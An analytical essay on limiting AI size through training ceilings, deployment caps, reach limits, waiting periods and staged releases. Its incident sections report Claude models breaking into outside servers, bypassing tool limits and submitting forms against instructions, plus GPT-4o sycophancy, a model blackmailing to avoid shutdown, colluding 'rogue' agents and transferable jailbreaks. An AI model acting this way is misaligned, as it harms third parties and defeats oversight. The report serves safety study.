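Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The permanent ban would depend on a system's capabilities, not the size of its training run, so regulators would need a way to recognise a forbidden system before a company finished it.

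Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a milder law on 30 November that would slow the largest developers without capping the size of their models. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it and meet safety requirements before going further, and the government could block models that independent testers found unsafe. The law might also make companies wait before using a new model to develop its successor.

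Critics doubted this would be enough. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said the industry could still get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that judging models one at a time would fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. Regulators might then approve dangerous projects.

This is a good argument for a compute ceiling, which regulators can apply without first judging the model. But they face much the same uncertainty when they decide how high to set it.

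The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes other options, including rules on how companies allocate their compute and limits based on estimated risk. A limit on risk could reward a company for using a safer algorithm that is ten times less efficient, which a limit on FLOP would discourage. However, the risk estimates would be subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could do more damage with a limit on risk than with a limit on FLOP.

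### The case against a ceiling

In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

IFP, a US think tank, points out that more advanced AI could bring faster economic growth and new cures for diseases. If a ceiling delays a cure by five years, people the cure would have saved will die in the meantime, even if no AI disaster would have happened. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would sacrifice benefits. They would limit the loss by letting people keep using existing models and by exempting safe uses.

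IFP suggests waiting until automated AI research reaches a dangerous level and then giving companies incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as running existing models and finding new applications for them. This would cost less than a ceiling set well in advance if the danger turned out to be distant but, unlike the ceiling, it requires regulators to recognise the danger in time.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even if both countries stopped, others might catch up within a few years. An agreement would therefore have to cover the whole world, with export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join. Barnett writes that extreme cases might call for military force. An attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centres could itself cause an irrecoverable loss,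 so a government would have to weigh that danger against the one it was trying to prevent.

Supporters of a ceiling can point to nuclear arms control as evidence that it is feasible. Under the START I treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and its successors carried out hundreds of inspections at each other's sites within a few years, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. But AI chips are harder to supervise than missiles because they have many legitimate uses, and countries may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their proposed agreement doesn't yet exist, and suggest building up to the agreement in stages.

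They also warn that their plan could go out of date. It lets people keep using existing models because those of 2025 seemed safe enough, and it was meant to take effect before AI could automate much of AI research. Once AI can do that, they write, governments would have to control inference as well as training. If AI agents become able to do most of the research themselves, a ceiling on new training runs would not be enough, because the ban on research would also have to cover what people do with existing models.

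## Limits on the scale of deployment

A cap on the size of training runs doesn't restrict models that already exist, and anyone who has such a model can run as many copies as their chips allow. A developer or regulator can impose deployment limits on a model already in use, tighten them after an accident, and relax them once the cause is clear. How much these limits reduce the worst possible loss depends on what they restrict.

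### Four factors in the loss

Suppose a company uses AI agents to pay invoices. It runs 1,000 copies of one model, and each copy makes 60 payments an hour. After an update, one payment in every hundred goes to the wrong account, with an average loss of $500. Staff take ten hours to notice the fault and stop the agents. The loss is

1,000 × 60 × 1/100 × $500 × 10 = $3 million.

The fault rate of one in a hundred depends on how well the developer built and tested the update. Limits on deployment can change the other four numbers: the number of copies, the speed of each, their reach (here, how much money a payment can move), and the time until someone stops them.

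| Limit | Factor it changes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $3 million |
| At most 250 copies | Copies | $750,000 |
| At most 30 payments an hour per copy | Speed | $1.5 million |
| Small payments only, so a wrong one loses $100 on average | Reach | $600,000 |
| An alarm that stops every copy within an hour | Time | $300,000 |

Limits on copies and speed also reduce the number of correct payments. If the company still has 60,000 invoices an hour to pay, it will need four deployments of 250 copies. If all four run the same faulty update, they will still lose $3 million in total. The alarm has little downside for the company unless it goes off by mistake.

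The table treats the factors as independent, but how long a fault takes to detect often depends on scale. Suppose staff notice the fault only after 6,000 wrong payments. This takes ten hours with 1,000 copies and forty hours with 250, but the loss is $3 million either way. If four separate companies ran 250 copies each, and each noticed the fault only after 6,000 errors of its own, the total loss would be $12 million. Dividing a deployment among several operators can therefore make a shared fault more costly, unless they pool their error reports.

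### A ceiling on inference rate

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes capping inference at 10^20 FLOP/s, alongside the ceiling on training. The limit applies to a whole AI system, including any connected models and other software. Companies would also have to report models that run above 10^18 FLOP/s. At first they could send quarterly estimates, but eventually they would attach a cryptographic record of the computation to each output.

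The ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s is equivalent to about 320,000 A100 chips running at their rated speed. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a very large model that uses a trillion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP to produce a token. At the ceiling, it could produce 50 million tokens a second. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, the limit allows a million copies to work together.

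The 1,000 payment agents would use 10^17 FLOP/s if they ran on a model that large. The company would not have to report that amount, and it is only a thousandth of the ceiling, so the ceiling would do nothing about a fault like theirs. Aguirre proposed it to back up the ceiling on training, because a developer can also get more out of a finished model by using more compute to run it.

Aguirre's chip licences could do more to limit the harm from ordinary faults, because they can shorten the time it takes to shut a model down. If each licence covers an hour of computing, a faulty model can run for at most an hour after the governor stops renewing the licences. This works only if someone has noticed the fault and the chips have the necessary controls.

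### Limits on requests, permissions and spending

Most developers that offer a model over the internet can already restrict how people use it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer that discovers a danger could block particular users, limit the number of outputs per hour, disable features, prohibit high-stakes uses or withdraw the model.

One of their hypothetical cases illustrates how a limit on requests can affect the ways people use a model, as well as how much they use it. A company raises the number of prompts customers can send per hour. Under the old limit, software that ran the model as an agent had to stop several minutes into each hour, so few people found it useful. Once the software can run continuously, many people start using it, including a group that runs a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company then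 restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in safety-critical work, such as emergency services.

O'Brien and colleagues note that such measures largely don't work for models whose weights anyone can download. Limiting the number of outputs also doesn't help much when a single output is enough to do the harm. For dangerous biological designs, they suggest filtering the model's outputs.

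*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes nested barriers that limit what each agent can affect, which engineers call "blast radius control". The innermost is a sandbox, a closed environment in which the agent's programs run. The next layers restrict files, network connections and the rate of requests to other services, and the outermost caps spending. The layers matter because actions that are safe individually can do damage together.

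A spending cap gives the clearest bound on the loss from a single agent. But if 1,000 agents may each spend $1,000 a day, a fault they all share can cost $1 million a day, so the owner also needs to cap their total spending.

Every barrier also makes the agent less useful. Huang and Zhou say the main difficulty is finding the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still do its job. An alternative is to ask a person to approve each risky action, but people who see too many requests start approving them by reflex.

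Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also recommend limiting the reach of AI systems, partly because nobody yet understands well enough which abilities or tendencies would cause people to lose control of a system. Operators can set permissions without knowing this. The researchers would give each system only the permissions its task requires and check whether a failure could spread to connected systems. They expect these limits to become harder to maintain because companies and governments have strong reasons to use more capable systems in more important settings. Future systems might also manipulate users into granting them more access.

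Who can stop the agents also matters. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three situations. A company that runs every agent in a system can shut them all down. On a platform shared by several companies, each can stop only its own agents and must rely on agreed rules for the rest. On the open internet, there may be no central authority. A company might stop its own agent within minutes but still be unable to stop what other agents are doing in response.

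### Anthropic's incidents in 2026

Anthropic published several accounts in 2026 of its Claude models acting on real computer systems without permission. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) appeared on 9 October and described the real-world impact of its cases as minimal. They fell into four groups:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw
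- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- reaching data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Anthropic's own web tool

Little in the details suggests that the size of the deployment kept the damage small. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model found a flaw that let it run commands on the university's server, and used that access to finish the calculations. The same access might have allowed it to do much more damage. In two other cases, Mythos 5 obtained data without paying the usual fee, but the data was already public.

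The most serious-sounding case involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On 18 July, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The department's system, which Anthropic did not control, flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

These cases also show how limits on reach can fail. Haiku's instructions for the example tasks prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. In another evaluation, its instructions were to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form anyway because it expected another confirmation page. In the link-shortening cases, several models got around a technical restriction.

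More serious break-ins had come to light in the summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the evaluations to the real internet. The incidents involved several models, so using a variety of models did not protect against this shared cause.

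Anthropic ran these evaluations on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. This limit on reach did hold, and it protected Anthropic and its customers, but not outside organisations reachable over the internet.

Anthropic responded to the October cases mostly by limiting what its models could reach. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable, and it ended some public evaluations or moved them offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It also began to remove or fix training environments that rewarded models for working around restrictions on their tools.

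Other changes shortened the time to detection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and suspicious. It watches for models that try to escape a test or unexpectedly get internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tried its updated web tools on the October cases, the tools blocked all of them. This is encouraging, though cases that engineers have already studied are easier to block than new ones.

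Detection had been slow until then:

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Earliest of the other three break-ins | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 |

Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and missed the January break-in. After finding it, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The wider search found no other cases as serious as the four already known.

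### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement as one of five principles for legislation. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait considerably. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

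During the wait, the model can still do other work, with the same number of copies running at the same speed. The rule only keeps it out of the research that produces its successor until the wait ends. This gives staff time to find a fault before the model writes training code or data that might pass the fault on to the successor.

Waits of 14 or 60 days are short compared with the delays in the table, where even the police tip went unnoticed for 72 days. A 90-day wait would have been long enough to discover the tip but not the January break-in. This comparison somewhat understates the value of waiting, because staff would spend the time actively looking for faults, and Anthropic now has better monitoring. But if nobody looks, a fault that would have gone unnoticed for months will still go unnoticed for that long.

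Critics have focused on how little a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of models would lead to an AI that Anthropic could not stop. He calculates that six 14-day waits would delay that AI by only 84 days, even if no progress happened during the waits.

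However, some progress would continue. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the idea in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days, because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly weaker. Both figures depend on the forecast of how quickly AI will speed up its own development, and both are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

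Lifland (2026), writing for the same forecasting group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably require international coordination.

### Staged release and the GPT-4o update

In a staged release, a developer updates a few users at a time, much as cloud engineers do with cells. Suppose a developer gives an update to 1% of users for three days, to 10% for the next three, and then to everyone. If staff find a fault after three days, it will have done 1% of the damage it would have done in an immediate release. If they find it after ten days, all users will have had the update for the last four, and the fault will have done 43% of the damage it would have done in an immediate release.

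OpenAI's faulty update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows how quickly one change can reach many people. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, at a time when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users excessively, agreed with them too readily, and could encourage their anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI described what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

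By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about another 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days. OpenAI could end it for everyone because it controlled the model and still had the old version.

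OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and the results of its automatic tests also looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery, and the company went ahead. The updated model flattered users partly because OpenAI had trained it to earn a thumbs-up from them, and users tend to like agreement.

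A longer trial might not have prevented the wider release, because people in the trial were reacting to the same quality that had gone wrong in training, and their approval counted in favour of the update. Splitting ChatGPT into a hundred services with 5 million weekly users each would not have helped if all of them had installed the update in the same two days. A staged release works when the stages are far enough apart in time and staff know what to measure.

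### Many deployments of one model

The payment example assumed that four deployments of the same update would share its fault, which is usually the safest assumption for copies of one model. Copies can behave differently because they receive different instructions and data. An agent that handles invoices in one currency might never receive the input that triggers a fault in another copy. But a person who knows the trigger can send it to every copy, and as Nagaraj and Lee showed, adding more copies doesn't dilute a fault in the model.

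Using models from several developers should help, but their errors are not independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, using results from two public test collections and a task that matched CVs to jobs. On one collection, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four possible answers, so models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

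Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, tended to make more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a different measure of similarity and also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If this continues, having several suppliers will give less protection as models improve.

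The difference matters when one model checks another. Suppose each gives a wrong answer to 10% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions, and they would give the same wrong answer on about 0.33%. If instead the checker is wrong on half the questions the first model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they will agree on a wrong answer for 3% of questions, about nine times as many.

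Test questions are a limited guide to accidents, because models that choose the same wrong answer on a test may not make the same damaging mistake, such as deleting a database, when deployed. Research on deliberate attacks gives more direct evidence. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) describes how strings of characters found using small open models made those models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on larger commercial models whose internals the researchers could not examine. They succeeded in 66% of attempts on Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% on Anthropic's Claude 2. These models are now old, but the range suggests that some pairs of models fail much more independently than others, and that operators have to measure this independence instead of assuming it.

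Like the rules for explosives stores and bank loans, a rule for AI deployments could count deployments together unless their owners show that they would fail separately. Two services that run the same weights and install updates at the same time would count as one unit, even if different companies owned them. Services that run different models might count separately, but only after tests showed that the same inputs did not usually make both fail.

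### Insurers and simultaneous losses

Insurers have a financial interest in whether AI failures are independent. An insurer can cover many clients because usually only a few make claims in the same year, and premiums from the rest pay for those claims. If one faulty model causes losses for thousands of clients at once, the premiums may not cover the claims.

The Financial Times reported in *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* (November 2025) that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

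An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million caused by one company's AI agent, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Ten thousand losses of $1 million each would total $10 billion, at least 20 times the single loss.

From January 2026, insurers could also add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. Verisk, which supplies policy wording to much of the US insurance industry, wrote these optional exclusions. Some specialist insurers instead sell cover for AI errors. An exclusion protects the insurer but does not reduce the damage from an accident, and it leaves each client to pay for its own share of a failure that none of them could have prevented.

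The exclusions show that companies used to handling very large single losses are more worried about many moderate losses caused by one failure. They don't prove that such a failure is likely, because insurers have little past data for setting prices and may prefer to exclude a risk they can't estimate.

### The costs of staying small

Limits on deployment, like a ceiling on training, delay a model's benefits. Sudden limits can also cause harm when people depend on a model, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend arranging fallback systems before an emergency.

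Delaying the release of US models may be less likely to give Chinese companies the lead than opponents in the United States often fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If US companies held each new model back for an extra six months, their Chinese competitors would also have to wait to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. The US companies would still lose revenue.

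Small deployments also provide less evidence about safety. Suppose a fault occurs once in every million conversations. A trial of 100,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of revealing it, and the developer would need about 3 million conversations for a 95% chance. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, the fault would occur about 100 times a day.

A trial that finds no faults can give false confidence. After 100,000 conversations without a fault, the developer can be 95% sure only that the fault rate is below about 1 in 33,000. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate just under that would still produce about 3,000 faults daily. The small trial did little harm, but the developer may take its result as a reason to remove the limit.

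Restricting reach has a similar drawback. Switching off live internet access in Anthropic's evaluations will reduce accidental damage to other people's websites, but it will also provide less evidence of how its models behave on real websites. Tests on realistic copies can supply some of that evidence. In one of the October cases, however, a practice copy of a government form failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, and the model submitted the real form instead.

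A developer can gather evidence more safely by running more copies while keeping each one's permissions narrow. If the payment company wants to find a fault that affects one payment in a million, it could let all 1,000 agents prepare payments and have a separate program compare them with the invoices before any money moves. At 60,000 payments an hour, the agents would prepare 3 million in 50 hours, and the company would learn about the fault without sending money to the wrong account.

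## When damage does not depend on the size of its source

A tank can't spill more oil than it holds, so limiting its volume limits the spill. But a dropped match can burn down a forest because the fire feeds on the trees, so halving the match wouldn't halve the area burned. If some AI failures spread like fires, limiting the size of each system could leave the worst-case loss unchanged.

### Spills and fires

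Damage is stock-limited if it can use up only what the failed unit held, and spreading if it draws on resources outside the unit.

In 1995, the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on three Tokyo commuter lines, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The gas couldn't reproduce, so the amount released limited the harm it could do. Smallpox can reproduce, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* cites an estimate that it killed five to eight million Aztecs between 1519 and 1520, after Europeans brought it to the Americas. That toll depended on how many people lacked immunity, and hardly at all on how many infected people came ashore.

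When damage spreads, the total barely depends on the size of its source, so the source's damage exponent is close to zero. Splitting the source therefore doesn't reduce the worst loss and only adds chances for damage to start.

Foresters limit the damage from a fire by limiting its fuel. If firebreaks divide a forest of 10,000 hectares into 100 equal blocks, one match can burn at most 100 hectares, provided the fire doesn't jump a break. Size limits can therefore reduce damage that spreads, but only if they apply to whatever lets it spread. For AI, that is mostly computers, money and people outside the developer's control.

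### Harms that need only one success

Someone trying to build a weapon may lack only one piece of advice. If one copy of a model supplies it, running a million more copies does not increase the harm.

Limiting the scale of deployment can make such a success less likely. Suppose people send a model 1,000 dangerous requests a year and its safeguards have a 99.9% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 63%. With 100 such requests it would be about 10%, but any resulting attack would be just as bad. A cap on the number of copies might not reduce dangerous requests much, since a determined attacker will probably wait longer for an answer than a casual user.

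A ceiling on training compute works only if no permitted model can help someone cause a catastrophe. This condition is especially hard to meet in biology. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that a relatively lightweight model, trained further on genetic data, can design new viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have done this with specialised models, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that killed *E. coli*. A ceiling designed for large general-purpose models could permit such specialised models.

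Reach is also harder to limit for a model that gives advice than for an agent that pays invoices, because giving advice requires no password or bank account. The developer can only control who may ask and which answers reach them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities. The research organisation RAND recommends adding protections outside the model, such as screening purchases of the materials an attacker would need. Those protections still help after a model has given a harmful answer.

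Current models clearly help beginners with the part of biology that people do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compares novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate across eight sets of tasks. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better still, so the novices weren't getting all the help available.

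*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that earlier studies of AI assistance with hands-on laboratory work were rare, and that they were very small or short. Transformer notes that successful biological attacks are exceedingly rare, partly because few people have both the motive and the expertise. AI could give more people that expertise, but the evidence that it has done so is limited.

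Safeguards on the newest models seem to work fairly well, with some lapses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found OpenAI's model highly capable in biology, though not distinctly more capable than its predecessors. The versions with full safeguards refused every request in a test about evading biological screening. An early version without the outer layer of filters rarely refused, and OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it.

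Intent is harder to judge than capability. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially worrying research efforts in 30 days of activity. The people in the five cases described in detail were working scientists, and Anthropic couldn't be sure whether any of them meant harm.

### Software that spreads itself

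A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. The Slammer worm of 2003 was only 376 bytes long, yet it infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. The damage depended on how many machines ran the faulty software it exploited.

If an AI system released a worm, a cap on deployment would restrict the copies of the AI that its developer ran, but the victims' computers would spread the worm. A training ceiling would help if it kept every permitted model too weak to write an effective worm. A limit on reach would help most, because it could keep the worm from getting out. Once the worm was out, its spread would depend on whether each infected machine infected more than one other, which would depend on how quickly owners patched their software.

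The Hugging Face break-in shows that AI agents can get into another company's systems without a person directing them, which is one part of a spreading attack. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns against treating evidence for one step towards a catastrophe as evidence for every step. After the first failure, the harm still has to spread widely, overcome attempts to stop it and prevent recovery.

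### Systems that acquire resources

An AI system that could get money, rent computers and run copies of itself would not stay at the size its developer chose. If the number of copies doubled every month, one copy would become about 1,000 in ten months and about a million in twenty.

Sienicki and Sienicki explain that a system might seek more resources and continued operation without anyone asking it to, because these can be useful for many goals. They do not conclude that every capable AI will seek power, since that depends on the system and its constraints.

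Stix and colleagues classify cases of lost control by severity and by persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt. In a "bounded" case, people can still contain the damage, which may be very serious, though doing so may require great sacrifices. A "strict" case ends in human extinction. An AI that acquires resources is dangerous largely because the harm becomes more persistent. The developer can switch off its own computers, but copies of the AI may be running on machines that nobody has thought to check.

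There is better evidence that present models are willing to resist human control than that they are able to. In *AI Survival Stories: Responses to Critics*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a test in which a model planned to replace a competing model's weights with its own. In another, a version of Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. Neither test shows that a model could pay for its own computers for months while people tried to stop it.

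The three kinds of limit would affect these harms differently:

| Harm | Ceiling on training compute | Cap on deployment scale | Limit on reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a weapon | Works if no permitted model can help | May make success rarer, but no less harmful | Makes success rarer, but no less harmful |
| Self-spreading software | Works if no permitted model can create it | Doesn't restrict copies on victims' machines | Works until one copy gets out |
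| Acquiring resources | Works if no permitted model can support itself | Delays growth after an escape | Works until the system gets around it |

Only the training ceiling could rule out all three harms, but nobody knows how low it would have to be.

### Many small systems together

A low ceiling could still fail if many small systems can together do what one large system could. That depends on the task. Suppose each small system has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in a program. If their attempts are independent, 100 systems have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and 500 have a 99% chance. But if the task includes a step that none of them can do, adding more systems doesn't help.

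Voting can also turn weak systems into a strong one. If 101 systems each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. AI models tend to make similar mistakes, so voting would help less in practice.

In these examples the systems deliberately share a goal, divide the work and combine the results. The Irish Times published a report that 700 "rogue" OpenAI agents worked together on a hack through an unsanctioned message board. A regulator could count cooperating agents as one unit, as the MIRI draft does with networked chips, but only if it knew they were connected. Counting those 700 agents separately would have badly underestimated the size of the unit.

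Systems can also do harm together without cooperating. Suppose 1,000 companies use purchasing agents that double their orders whenever supplies run short. One late delivery makes a few agents order more, which worsens the shortage and leads the rest to do the same. The agents share no plan and exchange no messages, so a rule about cooperating agents wouldn't cover them. Limiting the size of each agent wouldn't help either, but suppliers could limit how much each customer may order during a shortage.

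Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slower version, in which institutions hand over one decision after another to AI until people have no realistic way to take them back. This can happen without an accident or any single large system. Delegation doesn't have to end this way, because people may keep the power to reverse it.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask whether several superintelligent AIs would be safer than one. Suppose each AI has an even chance of sharing human values. Humanity would then have an even chance of surviving a single AI. With many AIs, about half would share human values, and if they bargained with the rest, humanity would survive with about half of all resources. A cautious person should prefer many AIs to one.

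They then list reasons this might fail. The AIs might fight instead of bargaining, the hostile ones might find humanity easy to destroy, and the friendly ones might be weaker because making them safe had reduced their capabilities. The calculation also assumes that the AIs turn out well or badly independently. If developers trained them in similar ways, the AIs could all turn out badly.

### The climber who will fall

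A size limit might do nothing, but the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025) that safety measures can also make the eventual disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so giving it to her would be wrong.

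The AI version has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. (Their suggested definition of failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. If we provide safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

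It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Suppose AI's power starts at 1 and doubles every year, and the damage from a failure is proportional to power. A failure in year 3 does 8 units of damage. A measure that delays the failure until year 6 raises the damage to 64. Even a measure that makes disasters much rarer has this drawback, because it gives AI more time to gain power before the first disaster.

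The argument doesn't apply to most ordinary precautions. Locking a door, for example, doesn't make burglars more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues concede that checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft, and so to worse crashes, but they think air travel is worth that harm. They would worry more if aviation were heading towards vehicles that each carried millions of people.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve faster than danger grows. They argue that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a programmer or an off switch. Each improvement also gets harder as safety nears perfection, while destruction needs no precision. And even if safety kept pace with danger on average, one period in which it fell behind could be enough for a catastrophe.

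Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, accept that no safeguard can be perfectly reliable but point out that developers can combine several. This helps only to the extent that the safeguards fail independently. They compared seven methods of making AI safe and tentatively concluded that many of the methods' weaknesses overlap. A size limit could be valuable because it would fail for different reasons, since a flaw in how a developer trains a model to behave well would not also give the model more chips.

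### Lasting and temporary limits

A permanent size limit can avoid the conclusion by making the third premise false. If the climber is never allowed above four feet, she can fall many times without dying. In the numerical example, a permanent cap at a power of 4 would limit the damage to 4, whether the failure came in year 3 or year 30.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne mention bans on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. One reader, commenting online on their abstract, objected that they had overlooked the main safety measure people were calling for, pausing or halting development.

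The cap has to apply to the power of AI systems. A fixed ceiling on training compute would slow the growth in power but not stop it, because algorithms would keep improving. A permanent cap would also mean giving up many of AI's benefits. Dung and Mai use the example of a rule against building anything more powerful than the AI of 2010. Such systems couldn't cause a catastrophe, but many developers would ignore the rule because they would have to give up so much.

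The argument applies more strongly to a temporary limit. Such a limit helps if the first failure happens while it is in force. Otherwise, training runs and deployments start growing again with the failure still to come, and they may grow faster than before. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory whose compute quadruples every year. If the laboratory starts a year late, it can follow its original research schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

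The outcome then depends on how the laboratory uses the time. Gan separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. A pause removes the second danger while it lasts, but the first keeps building up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a slowdown. Developers reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but they also spend more months at that level.

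Suppose existing models carry a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each month, so a year's pause adds a risk of about 6%. Gan's scenario gives a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed. Converted to cumulative rates, which can be added together, the 75% becomes about 1.39 and the pause's 6% becomes about 0.06. By this rough calculation, the pause reduces overall risk if the year's research cuts the later cumulative rate by more than about 4%. Effective safety research should achieve that easily, but if the research achieves nothing, the pause only adds risk.

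In one of Gan's policies, the laboratory first puts all its compute into safety research and then follows the original schedule, using its spare compute for more safety work. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. These figures rest on forecasters' judgements, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The model therefore shows that a temporary limit could work, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether one would.

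### More time and earlier warnings

The best defence of size limits is that, even when damage spreads, starting smaller leaves more time to respond, and an early failure is more likely to be one that people can survive and learn from.

The extra time is easy to calculate. If a system starts with s copies and doubles them every d days, it reaches X copies after

d × log₂(X/s) days.

Suppose an escaped system becomes unstoppable at a million copies:

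| Doubling time | Time left from 10,000 copies | Time left from 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 6.6 months | 13.3 months |
| One week | 6.6 weeks | 13.3 weeks |
| One day | 6.6 days | 13.3 days |

If defenders need ten weeks, starting with fewer copies changes the outcome only when the copies double weekly. With monthly doubling, defenders would have enough time in either case, and with daily doubling they would be too late in both.

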